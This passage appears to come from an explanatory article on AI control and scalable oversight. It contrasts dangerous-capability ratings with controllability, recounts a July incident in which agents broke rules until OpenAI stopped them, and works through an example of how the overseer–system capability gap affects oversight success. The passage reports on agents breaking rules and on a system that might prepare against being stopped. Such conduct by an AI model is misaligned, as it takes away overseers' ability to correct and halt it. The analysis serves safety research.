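OpenAI's rating at least went against its commercial interest, which makes it more believable. But both ratings measure dangerous abilities, not whether people can control the model. A model could be excellent at hacking and still stop whenever people told it to, while one that knew nothing about weapons could be impossible to stop. A low rating for the present model is also weak evidence about a successor with abilities that the tests did not cover.

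### From present systems to a superintelligence

Rohin Shah's forecast that AI would fail in minor ways before it failed in catastrophic ones has held up so far. Developers now have thousands of transcripts of agents breaking rules without causing any deaths. What developers learn from them will help control a superintelligence only if it fails in similar ways. The agents in the July incident acted quickly and in large numbers, but OpenAI could still stop them once it knew what they were doing. The incident did not test whether people could stop a system that expected them to try and had prepared for it.

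The experiments are similarly inconclusive. They mostly found that oversight gets worse as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. But AI progress need not widen that gap if people can use better AI as overseers. In that case, the gap widens only if the system gains more from each improvement than its overseer does.

Suppose an overseer is always slightly less capable than the system it oversees, but currently has a 300-point advantage on the rating scale, enough for oversight to succeed 85 percent of the time. If each 100 points of general progress add 80 points to the overseer's rating and 100 to the other system's, the advantage will be gone after 1,500 points of progress, and oversight will succeed half the time. If the overseer instead gains 100 points and the other system 80, oversight will succeed 97 percent of the time after the same amount of progress.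 Engels and colleagues studied four games, and the overseer gained more in three of them and the other system in one. Nobody knows which of these games overseeing a superintelligence would resemble.
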